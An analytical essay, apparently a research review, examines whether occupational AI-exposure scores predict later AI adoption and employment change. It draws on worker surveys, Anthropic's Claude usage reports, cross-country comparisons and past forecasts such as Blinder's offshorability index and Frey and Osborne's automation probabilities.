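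Henseke found that the link between exposure and AI use was stronger among workers who controlled the order, method and speed of their tasks, but this effect disappeared after accounting for education, job content and workers' influence on decisions. Influence on decisions, such as shaping objectives and work processes, still had an independent effect, as did having a degree and a job with a lot of problem solving. This partly supports Bick and colleagues, though it suggests that a say in how the organisation works matters more than control over one's daily routine.

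Exposure still predicts AI use in Europe after adjusting for other traits, but less strongly. Workers whose jobs score one standard deviation higher are 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI, a large difference when the average is 12 per cent. The gap falls to 6.6 points after adjusting for education, job tenure and computer use, and to 4.9 after also adjusting for industry, workplace size and employment status. About half of the original link therefore comes from differences in the workers and workplaces. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of South Korean workers, also finds higher adoption in occupations that score higher on an index built with Felten and colleagues' method. In South Korea, 51.8 per cent of workers use generative AI for their work.

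The link between exposure and AI use is stronger in countries with more users. Across the 35 countries, the correlation between average adoption and the strength of the link is 0.89, and in Romania and Portugal even workers in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI. Henseke argues that this pattern isn't automatic, because an equal rise in every job would lift average adoption without strengthening the link. But one would expect it if use in each job equals its exposure score multiplied by a number that grows as the technology spreads. The pattern would support the claim that exposed jobs adopt AI sooner, as long as countries with few users will follow the same path as countries with many.

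In Britain, Henseke and colleagues tested their index of exposure to generative AI against reported use of AI software among nearly 5,800 workers in 2023 and 2024. Within the same broad occupational class, workers in jobs three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking were 22.6 percentage points more likely to use AI than those in jobs a quarter of the way up. The gap was 23.9 points for information-sharing software and 17.8 for decision-support software, so the index predicts the use of ordinary office software about as well as it predicts the use of AI.

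When Henseke and colleagues hold the use of other workplace technology constant, the effect of exposure on AI use falls from 22.6 to 14.9 points. About a third of the original link is therefore an effect of digital work in general. The adjusted effect ranges from 12.8 to 16.1 points across the nine models that rated the tasks. The true share due to digital work could be higher, since three yes-or-no questions about technology are a crude measure of how digital a job is. It could also be lower, because AI often arrives inside the software that the comparison holds constant, so the comparison may remove some of the real effect of exposure.

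The British index also adds to what older ones capture, since its effect is still 15.4 points with nine other exposure measures in the equation. But all of these results rely on workers' own reports, and Henseke and colleagues point out a possible circularity. The models that rated the tasks were trained on a great deal of text about which jobs AI will change. Workers may draw on the same public discussion when they decide whether a program they use counts as AI. The ratings and the survey answers would then agree for a reason unrelated to the work.

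Claude traffic provides a check on the ratings that does not depend on what workers think AI is. Tasks with higher exposure ratings drew more conversations, whichever of the nine models did the rating. The check is not fully independent, since newer models may have learned from text about how people use chatbots. In one of six comparisons between older and newer versions of a model, the newer version's ratings had moved towards the tasks people already bring to Claude.

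### Exposure across countries

Exposure seems to match current AI use most closely when whole countries are compared, but this is also where the index adds the least information. *The Jagged Global Economy*, by Arul Murugan and colleagues, gives 141 countries an exposure score by averaging the scores of 40 occupational groups, weighted by how many people work in each. Luxembourg has the highest score (0.37) and Burundi the lowest (0.14). Each occupational group has the same score in every country, so countries' scores can differ only because of their mix of jobs.

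Murugan and colleagues compared exposure scores with Anthropic's figures for Claude use per working-age person, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per person, and Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Exposure alone explains 61 to 81 per cent of the variation in these measures, but the share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91 per cent of the variation in exposure. The table shows how well each set of predictors does.

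| Adoption measure | Countries | Exposure alone | White-collar share alone | White-collar share and income | With exposure added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use | 114 | 76.9% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| ChatGPT ranking | 88 | 81.2% | 82.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Microsoft's estimate | 106 | 61.1% | 65.1% | 67.0% | 67.1% |

A count of white-collar jobs matches current AI use more closely than the exposure index does on all three measures. Once national income is also included, exposure adds at most a tenth of a percentage point. Its coefficient in the full equation is not statistically different from zero for any measure, and is slightly negative for two.

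Exposure could still be the reason that countries with many office workers use more AI. The data cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of white-collar share, because the two are nearly the same variable at the country level and there are only about a hundred countries to compare. The index is also limited in what it could add because it treats a secretary's work as the same in Lagos and London. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who wanted to know which countries use AI most could look up income and office employment instead of exposure scores. Murugan and colleagues say their measure is not a forecast of adoption.

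The British and European results are more favorable to the indices, since some of the link between exposure and AI use remains after adjusting for computer use or other software. An index of occupations can at least distinguish one office job from another, which a country's white-collar share cannot. But the clerical shortfall shows that the indices get some of these distinctions wrong. Medical secretaries and customer service representatives rank among the most exposed workers on zeta, yet both use AI much less than chief executives, whose scores are lower.

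### From a match to a lead

Three years after ChatGPT appeared, a score with no relation to current AI use would be a poor guide to who adopts AI next. The 2018 machine-learning score has no relation to current use, and alpha has almost none. The better scores rank occupations in roughly the same order as their current AI use.

Several of the indices also predate the surveys, so in a loose sense they did forecast adoption. But the comparisons don't include a measure of earlier adoption, so we can't tell whether the scores predict later adoption better than earlier adoption does.

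Bick and colleagues' data suggest that an occupation's current adoption rate predicts its later rate better than exposure scores do. Occupations' adoption rates in November 2025 have a correlation of 0.80 with their rates in May 2026, while the best exposure score has a correlation of 0.73 with average rates over all four survey waves. The true gap is probably larger, because each wave has few respondents per occupation, and the resulting sampling noise weakens the first correlation more than the second, which uses averages. However, six months is a short time, and old survey results should become less useful over longer periods.

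The large gaps between exposure and use don't settle whether exposure leads adoption either. About 17 per cent of medical secretaries use AI, compared with about 15 per cent of people who stock shelves and fill orders, even though far more of the secretaries' work suits AI. Later surveys of these two jobs would be a good test.

A finding by Bick and colleagues suggests that the gaps might even widen. Among workers who use AI, those who had already started six months earlier use it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. People whose other tasks suit AI are also more likely to use it for any given task. Bick and colleagues take this as evidence that experience with AI in one part of a job carries over to others, and they expect adoption to deepen as workers gain experience. However, early users may simply be keener on AI.

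If they are right, use will probably deepen first in fields such as computing and management, where many people already have that experience. Medical secretaries have few experienced colleagues to learn from and could fall further behind. Current adoption would then predict where use grows next better than exposure does, at least until employers bring AI into clerical work themselves.

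## Whether scores made earlier predicted later use

An exposure score can be said to predict AI use only if researchers fixed the score before that use occurred. Many researchers write "predicts" when they mean that two sets of figures from the same period are correlated. For example, a chart in *The Jagged Global Economy*, published in July 2026, is titled "National AI exposure predicts national AI adoption", but its adoption figures come from earlier that year. Researchers did publish a few other scores before generative AI had spread through workplaces.

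### Scores from 2023 and use in 2025 and 2026

Dominski and colleagues compared nine exposure measures with adoption rates from Bick and colleagues' survey of US workers, pooling the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. The comparison covers the 141 occupations that had an exposure score and at least 20 respondents. Adoption in the surveyed occupations averages 45 per cent and ranges from 5 to 87 per cent. The first seven rows of the table come from Dominski and colleagues' own staged index, and the last two from older work.

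| Exposure measure | Year of scoring | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | 2026 | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 2026 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 2026 | 0.57 |
| AI agents | 2026 | 0.57 |
| Rise from machine learning to agents | 2026 | 0.71 |
| Rise from machine learning to reasoning models | 2026 | 0.74 |
| Rise from chatbots to reasoning models | 2026 | 0.77 |
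| Eloundou and colleagues' ζ | 2023 | 0.73 |
| Felten and colleagues' language-modelling index | 2023 | 0.70 |

The two 2023 scores are the best evidence here that exposure scores can predict how occupations rank by adoption. Sorting the 141 occupations by zeta in 2023 would have put them in roughly the order of their adoption rates two to three years later, and zeta accounts for a little over half of the variation in adoption. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary match with current use because hardly anyone used generative AI at work in late 2022. An occupation's adoption rate in 2026 is therefore close to its growth since then, and the raters in 2023 had little adoption to copy.

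Beta, the version Eloundou and colleagues preferred, does worse than zeta, with a correlation of 0.63 in Bick and colleagues' data. Dominski and colleagues also do not check whether the scores predict use better than simple facts about a job, such as its pay or its share of office work.

Felten and colleagues' index suggests that such facts matter. The 0.70 comes from a 2023 version that focuses on language modelling. The 2021 original also covers areas of AI such as image recognition, and it reaches 0.73 in Bick and colleagues' data, which cover nearly the same occupations. Tailoring the index to chatbots apparently didn't improve its predictions. The most likely reason is that both versions mainly separate desk work from manual work, and a plain count of desk jobs might have predicted use just as well.

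Exposure to earlier machine learning does not predict generative AI use, whether it is measured by the index Dominski and colleagues made in 2026 or by the score other researchers set in 2018, years before chatbots. The 2018 score describes a different technology, which needed specialists trained in deep learning and spread narrowly. An index can therefore predict adoption only for the kind of AI it describes, and the 2023 scores may predict the use of AI agents poorly.

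AI use correlates most strongly, at 0.77, with how much an occupation's exposure score rose from chatbots to reasoning models. Its correlation with the chatbot-stage scores is only 0.40, although chatbots started the spread of AI. Dominski and colleagues explain that the level of exposure includes lasting features of the work, such as how digital it is, and that subtracting one stage from another removes them. The subtraction also cancels the points their formula can give to tasks that AI can neither speed up nor finish.

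The advantage over the older scores is small, however. With 141 occupations, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.69 to 0.83, so zeta's 0.73 is well inside it. The 0.77 also comes from the best of seven versions.

A rise in exposure can still be a poor guide to use in individual occupations. Between the machine-learning and agent stages, exposure rose by 56 points for web developers and 57 for software developers, but 43 per cent of web developers use generative AI, compared with 79 per cent of software developers. A group of miscellaneous food preparation workers had the smallest rise, at 9 points, yet 35 per cent of them use generative AI. Some of these gaps probably come from small samples.

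None of the nine correlations tests timing, since all nine would be the same if every occupation's adoption rate were half as high. The correlation for AI agents, for example, includes some adoption that happened before agents were widely used at work. Dominski and colleagues date that widespread use to January 2026, and two of the four survey waves took place before then.

### The hindsight problem

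Another weakness of the seven measures from 2026 is that recent models rated every stage, so information about later use could have influenced the ratings. Dominski and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Instructing these models to imagine the AI of early 2023 does not remove what they have learned about later use.

Suppose chatbots in 2023 suited the work of paralegals and bookkeepers equally well, but only paralegals started using them. A rater that year might have given both jobs a score of 60. A rater in 2026 who has read a lot about paralegals using chatbots might give paralegals 70 and bookkeepers 50. The new scores would match adoption better, but only because adoption had influenced them.

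The low correlation of 0.40 at the chatbot stage is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind, because a model that recalled which workers took up chatbots should have done better. Hindsight could still have influenced the ratings for reasoning models, and therefore the increases that fit adoption best, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

Researchers can also use adoption data to choose their measures. Dominski and colleagues use the rise in exposure instead of its level to study employment, and they cite the correlations with adoption to support that choice. They also report that scores for whole tasks track adoption slightly less well than scores for subtasks. If a measure's fit with adoption in 2025 and 2026 helped justify its design, that fit cannot also count as a successful forecast.

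A clean test has to use the scores that researchers published at the time. Rerunning the 2023 rubric with a current model would not be a fair test, because the model's training data would include later events. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI affects the pay-off from schooling and experience, uses Felten and colleagues' 2021 index partly because the index predates ChatGPT and could not have been fitted to what happened afterwards.

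In Bick and colleagues' data, the correlations between earlier scores and later use range from 0.08 for the 2018 machine-learning score to 0.73 for Felten and colleagues' 2021 index. Picking the best score after seeing the results relies on hindsight, so the full range is a better guide to how well the method predicts use than the highest correlation alone.

### A test from the machine-learning years

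Before ChatGPT, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) tested whether exposure predicted later adoption. For *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, they collected nearly all the job vacancies posted online in the United States from 2010. They scored the exposure of each establishment, meaning a single workplace, from the occupations it was hiring for at the start of the period. Then they checked which establishments went on to advertise for people with AI skills, such as machine learning. These advertisements grew quickly between 2010 and 2018, mainly at establishments whose workers did tasks that suited AI.

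One strength of the design is that each workplace's mix of jobs was fixed before the growth in AI hiring it is supposed to explain. But the three sets of occupation scores that Acemoglu and colleagues used (Felten and colleagues' scores, Webb's scores and the machine-learning score) were all published in 2018 or later. That was around the end of the hiring boom, when researchers could already see where machine learning was proving useful.

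Job advertisements are also a narrower measure of adoption than surveys of use. They suited the machine-learning era, when a firm usually had to hire specialists before it could use the technology. They don't capture office workers' use of chatbots. The study supports the idea that firms adopt AI for tasks it suits, but it can't show how closely current scores will track chatbot use.

At the level of whole industries, earlier use of AI may predict later use better than exposure does. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the share of firms in a sector that used AI in 2017 and the share that used it in 2025 and 2026. This is much higher than any of the occupation figures, but the comparison is not fair because there are only a few sectors and each averages over many firms.

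The 0.89 may reflect how much computing a sector already used more than anything specific to AI. The same study found that a sector's share of AI-using firms correlates at 0.92 with its use of cloud computing and 0.90 with its use of specialised software. A forecaster in 2018 could probably have predicted which sectors would lead in generative AI from which ones had bought the most computing. This may also explain why past AI use predicts current use while exposure to machine learning does not. Sectors that used AI in 2017 already had data, software and staff who could work with both, which are useful for any kind of AI.

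PC adoption offers a similar baseline for occupations. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI and the PC had very similar early adoption patterns across occupations. The US government first asked workers about computer use in 1984, so an exposure index should have to predict AI adoption better than a forecast that assumes AI will spread as the PC did.

### New tasks in Claude's logs

If capability leads adoption, use should spread to tasks that AI could already do but was not yet used for. Anthropic's successive data releases allow a partial check. The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, which covers November 2025, found that in 49 per cent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, compared with 36 per cent in an earlier estimate.

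Part of the rise from 36 to 49 per cent will have come from taking more samples, even though it looks like the spread that the theory predicts. The count pools every sample so far, so it can only go up. Suppose people use Claude for a task just often enough that it appears in half of all samples. Even if nobody's behaviour changes, the chance that Anthropic has seen the task at least once is 50 per cent after one sample, 75 per cent after two and about 88 per cent after three.

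The March *Anthropic Economic Index report* sampled another million Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 and a million records from the service that businesses connect to their software. The 49 per cent figure barely changed, and nearly all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples. Claude users evidently did not move into many new kinds of work during those three months. Use could still have grown undetected, because Anthropic's privacy filter removes small groups of conversations.

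The ten most common tasks did lose share on Claude.ai over the same period, but much of this fall had other causes than workers taking up neglected tasks. Some coding moved from Claude.ai to the business service, where the coding tool Claude Code splits each job into smaller requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent as new, more casual users signed up.

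Product launches change the usage data in the same way. Yin and Ogut compared the first and third releases of Claude data, which came before and after the launch of Claude Code. The share of use from computing occupations rose by 4.5 percentage points. Database architects' share grew 2.2-fold, but software testers' share grew only 1.1-fold. If existing users had simply done more of everything, the shares of all these jobs would have risen roughly in proportion, so the uneven growth suggests that the launch also changed the mix of users. The comparison is less exact because Anthropic grouped its task data differently in the first release.

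Anthropic changed its methods again for the next report, which covers spring 2026. It replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and added conversations from Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out largely on its own. These changes give a fuller picture of current use, but a task that first appears in the new data may be one that people were already doing with Claude.

The clearest sign that use is catching up with exposure scores is in clerical work, where surveys find much less use than the scores imply. Between August and November 2025, office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points to 13 per cent of the records from Anthropic's business service, though this is one quarter's change in one company's traffic. The January report attributes the rise to firms automating routine work such as email, document processing and scheduling. Surveys of workers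 could easily miss this automation. If a clinic's software answers appointment requests by itself, the receptionist may truthfully say that they don't use AI, even though AI now does part of their old job.

### Growth in the repeated surveys

Surveys that ask the same question every few months avoid the problem of changing products but have more sampling noise. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks the share of US workers who use generative AI for their jobs in eight waves from August 2024 to May 2026, with separate figures for broad groups of occupations. The table shows four of these groups, with production (mostly factory work) as the low-exposure case. The last two columns compare the average of the first four waves with the average of the last four.

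| Group | August 2024 | May 2026 | Average, first four waves | Average, last four waves | Gain in points | Later average ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 54.3% | 77.6% | 56.6% | 73.4% | 16.8 | 1.30 |
| Management | 55.9% | 71.9% | 51.4% | 65.2% | 13.8 | 1.27 |
| Business and finance | 48.0% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 58.1% | 15.8 | 1.37 |
| Production | 23.0% | 37.9% | 28.4% | 35.9% | 7.5 | 1.26 |
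| All workers | 33.3% | 45.2% | 33.0% | 41.7% | 8.6 | 1.26 |

Exposure looks like a poor guide to growth if only the first and last waves are compared, but single waves are unreliable. Between those two waves, use among production workers rose 14.9 points, about as much as among managers and more than among workers in business and finance. Bick and colleagues put use in business and finance at 48 per cent in November 2024, 31 per cent in February 2025 and 54 per cent in August 2025. Their figure for production fell by ten points between August and November 2025 and then recovered. Each wave surveys about 3,500 workers, of whom perhaps 130 work in computing, which implies a standard error of more than four points for that group.

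Averaging the waves gives a different result. Production gained about half as many points as the three more exposed groups, as one would expect from the claim about rank, but use grew by a similar factor in all four groups. Business and finance seems to have grown fastest, but only because of the odd February figure. Without that wave, its factor is also 1.26.

If each group's later use is about 1.3 times its earlier use, a forecaster who knows the earlier figures doesn't need an exposure score. The same was true in outcome A of the invented example, where every occupation's use grew by half. Four groups are too few to establish equal proportional growth, and each gain is uncertain by at least six points in either direction. So far, though, high-exposure groups show no sign of growing faster than their existing use would suggest.

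The waves also provide the closest evidence on timing. Overall adoption stayed between 31 and 33 per cent from August 2024 to February 2025, then rose in every wave. Bick and colleagues' figure for computing rose from 55 per cent in February 2025 to 71 per cent in August. Dominski and colleagues date the first reasoning models to September 2024 and their widespread use at work to January 2025, so the rise in computing followed a real gain in capability by a few months. This is only one episode, and other things changed in 2025 too. It also gives little support to the older indices, because zeta had the same value before and after the jump and so could not have signalled it.

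Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 Americans in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, repeating several of Bick and colleagues' questions word for word. They found that use of generative AI at work reached about 30 per cent in early 2025 and levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s later that year, while Bick and colleagues' figure kept rising. The two teams recruit from different commercial panels, and Hartley and colleagues include workers over 64, but neither difference clearly explains why their results diverge.

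The two surveys agree much more about which workers use AI than about how fast use is growing. Hartley and colleagues found that occupation groups with a beta score 0.10 higher have adoption rates about 5.5 percentage points higher, compared with 6.7 points in Bick and colleagues' data. Both also find that managers use AI more than their exposure implies and office workers less. The disagreement over growth therefore matters little when comparing scores with current use, but a great deal when testing whether scores predict later growth.

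Another obstacle is that the ranking of occupations by adoption barely changes over a few months. Adoption rates in November 2025 correlate at 0.82 with those of the previous August, 0.84 with those of the following February, and 0.80 with those of May 2026. Sampling noise lowers all three correlations by about the same amount, so the small drop at six months roughly measures how much the ranking really changed. By this estimate, the true correlation over six months is above 0.9, and current adoption leaves less than a fifth of the variation in later adoption for anything else to explain. Six months is therefore too short to show that an index predicts later adoption, even if the index is good.

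### The missing regression

No study appears to have regressed later adoption on a frozen exposure score while holding earlier adoption constant. Henseke and colleagues come close with their finding that AI use in Britain grew more in exposed jobs, but recent models produced the exposure scores. Anthropic has run the other half of the equation. Its January report regresses each US state's Claude use in November 2025 on its use in August:

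ln(use in November) = α + β × ln(use in August) + error

The estimate of β is about 0.77, which reflects general catch-up among states with low use. Adding a term for each state's exposure, using a published score such as zeta averaged over the state's mix of jobs, would test whether more exposed states catch up faster. However, three months is a short period, and fifty states are too few to separate exposure from closely related traits such as the share of computing jobs.

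Occupations would provide a better test, and some of the data are already public. FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries 137 series from Bick and colleagues' survey, some of them by occupation and industry. Data for the broad occupation groups go back to August 2024, but the standard classification has only 22 such groups. For the 141 detailed occupations, the four waves starting in August 2025 are a useful baseline. Another year of waves, starting in August 2027, would allow two years for the order of occupations to change.

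Sampling noise would be the main difficulty. Four waves contain nearly 14,000 workers, or about 100 for each detailed occupation. With that sample, an adoption rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of five points, and the change between two sets of four waves has a standard error of seven. The average adoption rate among workers rose by less than nine points between the two halves of the survey so far. A change in any one occupation would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, but changes across 141 occupations could reveal a pattern.

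Noise in the first year's adoption rates would also bias the test in favour of the index. To reduce this bias, researchers could randomly split that year's respondents in half and use one half's adoption rates to correct for errors in the other's. They would also need to commit to one published score before seeing the later data, and to control for each occupation's pay and computer use.

Researchers could use Claude's logs to run a version of the test on tasks. They could list the tasks missing from Anthropic's first releases, sort them by the labels Eloundou and colleagues gave them in 2023, and count how many in each category appeared later. If the 2023 labels predicted later use, missing tasks labelled E1 or E2 should have appeared in later releases much more often than those labelled E0. The comparison should use only ordinary chats on Claude.ai, so that the arrival of a new product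 is not mistaken for a new use.

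## What became of earlier predictions about exposed jobs

Today's exposure scores are too recent for a long-term test, but economists also scored jobs for earlier technologies, and enough time has passed to see what happened to those jobs. Most checks of those earlier scores look at employment instead of adoption. This is a harder test, because an index can correctly predict where people will use a technology and still be wrong about what happens to the jobs there.

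### Jobs that could move abroad

In the mid-2000s, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder worried that better communications would let firms move service jobs to cheaper countries, as they had already moved factory jobs. Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily people abroad could do the work. An earlier version of the scores came out in 2007.

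Blinder first asked whether the worker has to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, as in child care, the job cannot move abroad. If not, he asked whether the worker has to be close to colleagues or equipment. Data entry keyers don't, so their job is highly offshorable. Factory workers do, but the whole factory could be abroad, so most of their jobs count as offshorable too. Blinder and a research assistant then set the exact scores by judgement, using O\*NET's job descriptions. Computer programmers scored 100, billing clerks 90, accountants 72 and sales managers 26.

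Blinder's two most offshorable categories held 22 per cent of American jobs, or 29 per cent with the jobs he considered hard to move. He wrote that firms would move only a fraction of these jobs, and that his scores were a ranking, not probabilities. But *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) says Blinder also warned that tens of millions of workers would face new job insecurity, and thought official job projections should take offshoring into account. So readers had some reason to treat the index as a forecast.

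Adam Ozimek matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relationship between a job's score and its growth over the following decade, whether or not he weighted occupations by size. According to a New York Times report cited in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of the 26 highly offshorable occupations in the data gained jobs and 11 lost them. The 26 together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, while the next most offshorable category gained more than 1.5 million. Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, a platform for hiring remote freelancers, which stood to benefit from good news about remote work. But the scores and the census data are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

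Ozimek also found that the share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations with the highest scores. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly let Americans do it at home instead of hiring people abroad. The index therefore predicted the adoption of remote work rather well. The scores date from 2007, before this growth in home working, so the comparison resembles the test that researchers have yet to run on AI exposure. Ozimek does not report controlling for how much home working or computer use each occupation already had, so a simpler measure might have predicted the growth as well.

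The index did not indicate how many people would work from home. Only 5.2 per cent of workers did so in 2017, up from 3.3 per cent in 2000, and the share rose sharply only with the pandemic. Ozimek may also have reached his verdict on offshoring too early, since Blinder was looking a decade or two ahead. Fortune (2022) reported the economist Richard Baldwin's warning that people who can work from home should be afraid, because someone in India or elsewhere would do the same job for much less.

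Agreement among raters did not help predict job losses. In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Alan Krueger had workers and professional coders judge how offshorable jobs were. Every method put the share of offshorable jobs at about 25 per cent, and the three they preferred agreed 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Yet offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or layoffs.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

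Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate, first circulated in 2013, is the best known of the earlier predictions. With advice from machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. An algorithm then learned which O\*NET traits separated the two groups and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Jobs that need originality, persuasion or care for others got low probabilities, and jobs that depend on manual dexterity got high ones. About 47 per cent of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

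In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes the original paper's time frame for these jobs as "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". That is too vague to test against employment figures, but many readers took it to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear by about 2030. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) compared that reading with American employment from 2010 to 2023 and found little sign of mass displacement. The Bureau's own projections of gradual change were much closer to what happened.

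The ranking did better than the headline number. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, measured how much of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019 each set of predictions explains:

| Prediction | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|
| Official projections, made in 2010 | 25.6% |
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 18.5% |
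| Offshorability (Blinder's index averaged with a similar one) | 6.5% |
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities, on top of the official projections | a further 8.3% |

The last row is the kind of evidence a leading indicator needs. Telemarketers are a good example of what the index could add. The official projection in 2010 was that their number would grow by 7 per cent over the decade, but it fell by almost half. Frey and Osborne had given them a 99 per cent probability of automation. The 8.3 per cent is probably too high, because Atalay fitted the relationship to the same decade it explains, and a forecaster in 2010 would not have known how much weight to give the index.

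Frey and Osborne's predictions may also have succeeded for reasons largely unrelated to the advances in machine learning that prompted their paper. In Atalay's data, their probabilities correlate at 0.79 with a measure of how routine each job is, and ordinary computers had been replacing routine office and factory work for decades. A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article, also by Handel, examined the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as doomed and found that their employment generally followed trends that began before the recent advances in AI. Ranking jobs by how routine they are might therefore have predicted employment changes in the 2010s about as well.

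Results from other countries also support the ranking. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 38 occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 per cent in the safer half. But countries with riskier jobs did not have slower employment growth, and food preparation assistants, the occupation at highest risk, had the second-fastest growth. The study used the OECD's risk estimates, which put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk across its member countries and 10 per cent in the United States. The OECD published these estimates in 2018, near the end of the period, so they were not a true forecast of the changes.

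The ranking looks weaker in a 2022 report from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technology. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* reports a correlation of only 0.26 between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and job losses from 2013 to 2021, which means that the probabilities explain about 7 per cent of the variation. It also notes that the number of insurance underwriters, a job Frey and Osborne considered very likely to be automated, grew by 16.4 per cent. Atalay's higher figure probably comes partly from using broader groups of occupations, such as all textile and clothing workers, which averages out some of the noise in small occupations.

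Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, ran the newest check, covering 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in the jobs that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk and by 6 per cent in the moderate-risk ones. This difference is weak evidence against the ranking, because the high-risk group has only 36 occupations, each counted equally, and the number of people working as models rose by 131 per cent. Without models, the high-risk average is also a fall of about 6 per cent. The sample is also unusual because it includes only jobs with very high or very low scores on a measure of how well Microsoft's Copilot suits them.

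Frey and Osborne rated many writing, programming and customer service jobs as relatively safe, but judging by Copilot usage, such jobs are now among those that AI suits best. Their rankings predicted the continuing spread of ordinary computers fairly well, but they missed much of the work that language models would be used for ten years later.

### Patents, software and robots

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb tested the patent-matching method of measuring exposure on software and industrial robots, whose effects had already appeared. Employment and wages had fallen in the occupations highly exposed to each technology during the years when it spread. Webb then used the size of those declines to predict AI's effects.

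This is the most favourable result for any of the earlier indices, since the scores match the direction of change in both jobs and pay. But Webb made the scores after the changes had happened, and chose two technologies already known to have succeeded. A forecaster in 1980 would have had to score many other inventions, including ones that firms never bought. The test therefore can't show whether the scores would have helped predict which technologies would succeed, only which jobs the successful ones would affect.

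Using the past effects to predict the effects of AI also assumes that AI changes exposed jobs as software and robots did. A welding robot does the weld instead of the welder, but a chatbot's user often stays in charge of the result, so the same level of exposure could affect employment differently.

Webb's AI scores are also limited because they rely on patents available in 2019, before chatbots. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the scores match the use of generative AI much less closely than the best version of the 2023 scores does. The method passed its historical test partly because Webb could look up patents for the technologies that mattered, but the most important AI products did not exist yet in 2019.

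### Official projections and past trends

The obvious baseline for predicting a job's employment is its past growth. Maxim Massenkoff, who later helped develop Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, tested official forecasts against this baseline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published forecasts for individual occupations for about 80 years, often in words instead of numbers. Massenkoff used a language model to turn them into figures he could compare with later employment.

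According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), occupations that the Bureau expected to grow strongly did grow more than the others, but the forecasts were only slightly better than assuming that each job would keep growing as it had over the previous decade. The Bureau's analysts knew a great deal about each occupation, and in 1974 they correctly predicted that large shopping centres would reduce the number of deliveries truck drivers made. But in 1963 they had expected supersonic aircraft, which were never widely adopted, to slow the growth in airline jobs. Detailed knowledge of a technology evidently adds little to a forecast when nobody knows whether the technology will be widely used.

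If past growth predicts nearly as well as the official projections do, as Massenkoff found, much of the projections' 25.6 per cent in Atalay's table could come from extending past trends. Atalay does not compare the projections with past trends, or test whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities would improve predictions based on those trends.

The official forecasts tend to understate change, whereas the popular reading of Frey and Osborne overstated it. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the forecasts usually get the direction right but underestimate, by a factor of two to three, how much the mix of jobs will change. For example, they projected 23 per cent growth in the number of data scientists, and the actual figure was 553 per cent.

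### Which failures could happen again

Frey and Osborne ranked jobs fairly well, but readers took their 47 per cent figure as the share of jobs that would disappear. AI exposure scores are easy to misread in the same way. Part of the problem is that one job title can cover very different work. The Bureau's 2022 article notes that some estimates put the number of American drivers vulnerable to self-driving trucks at three million, although only 1.7 million drive heavy trucks, and some of those drive cement mixers rather than hauling freight long distances.

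Blinder's kind of error, in which firms use the technology in an unexpected way, is also likely to recur, and it could affect forecasts of adoption as well as employment. Suppose an index correctly rates customer service as highly exposed. Staff might use AI to write their replies, a company might install software that answers customers without staff, or customers might ask a chatbot and never contact the company. A survey of customer service workers would record only the first as adoption, even though the index was right about the tasks in all three cases.

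The risk of scoring jobs against the wrong technology is greater now than it was in 2013. Nearly a decade passed before language models undermined Frey and Osborne's list of safe jobs. Since then, chatbots, reasoning models and agents have followed one another within about three years, so a score can become outdated before researchers have collected enough data to test it.

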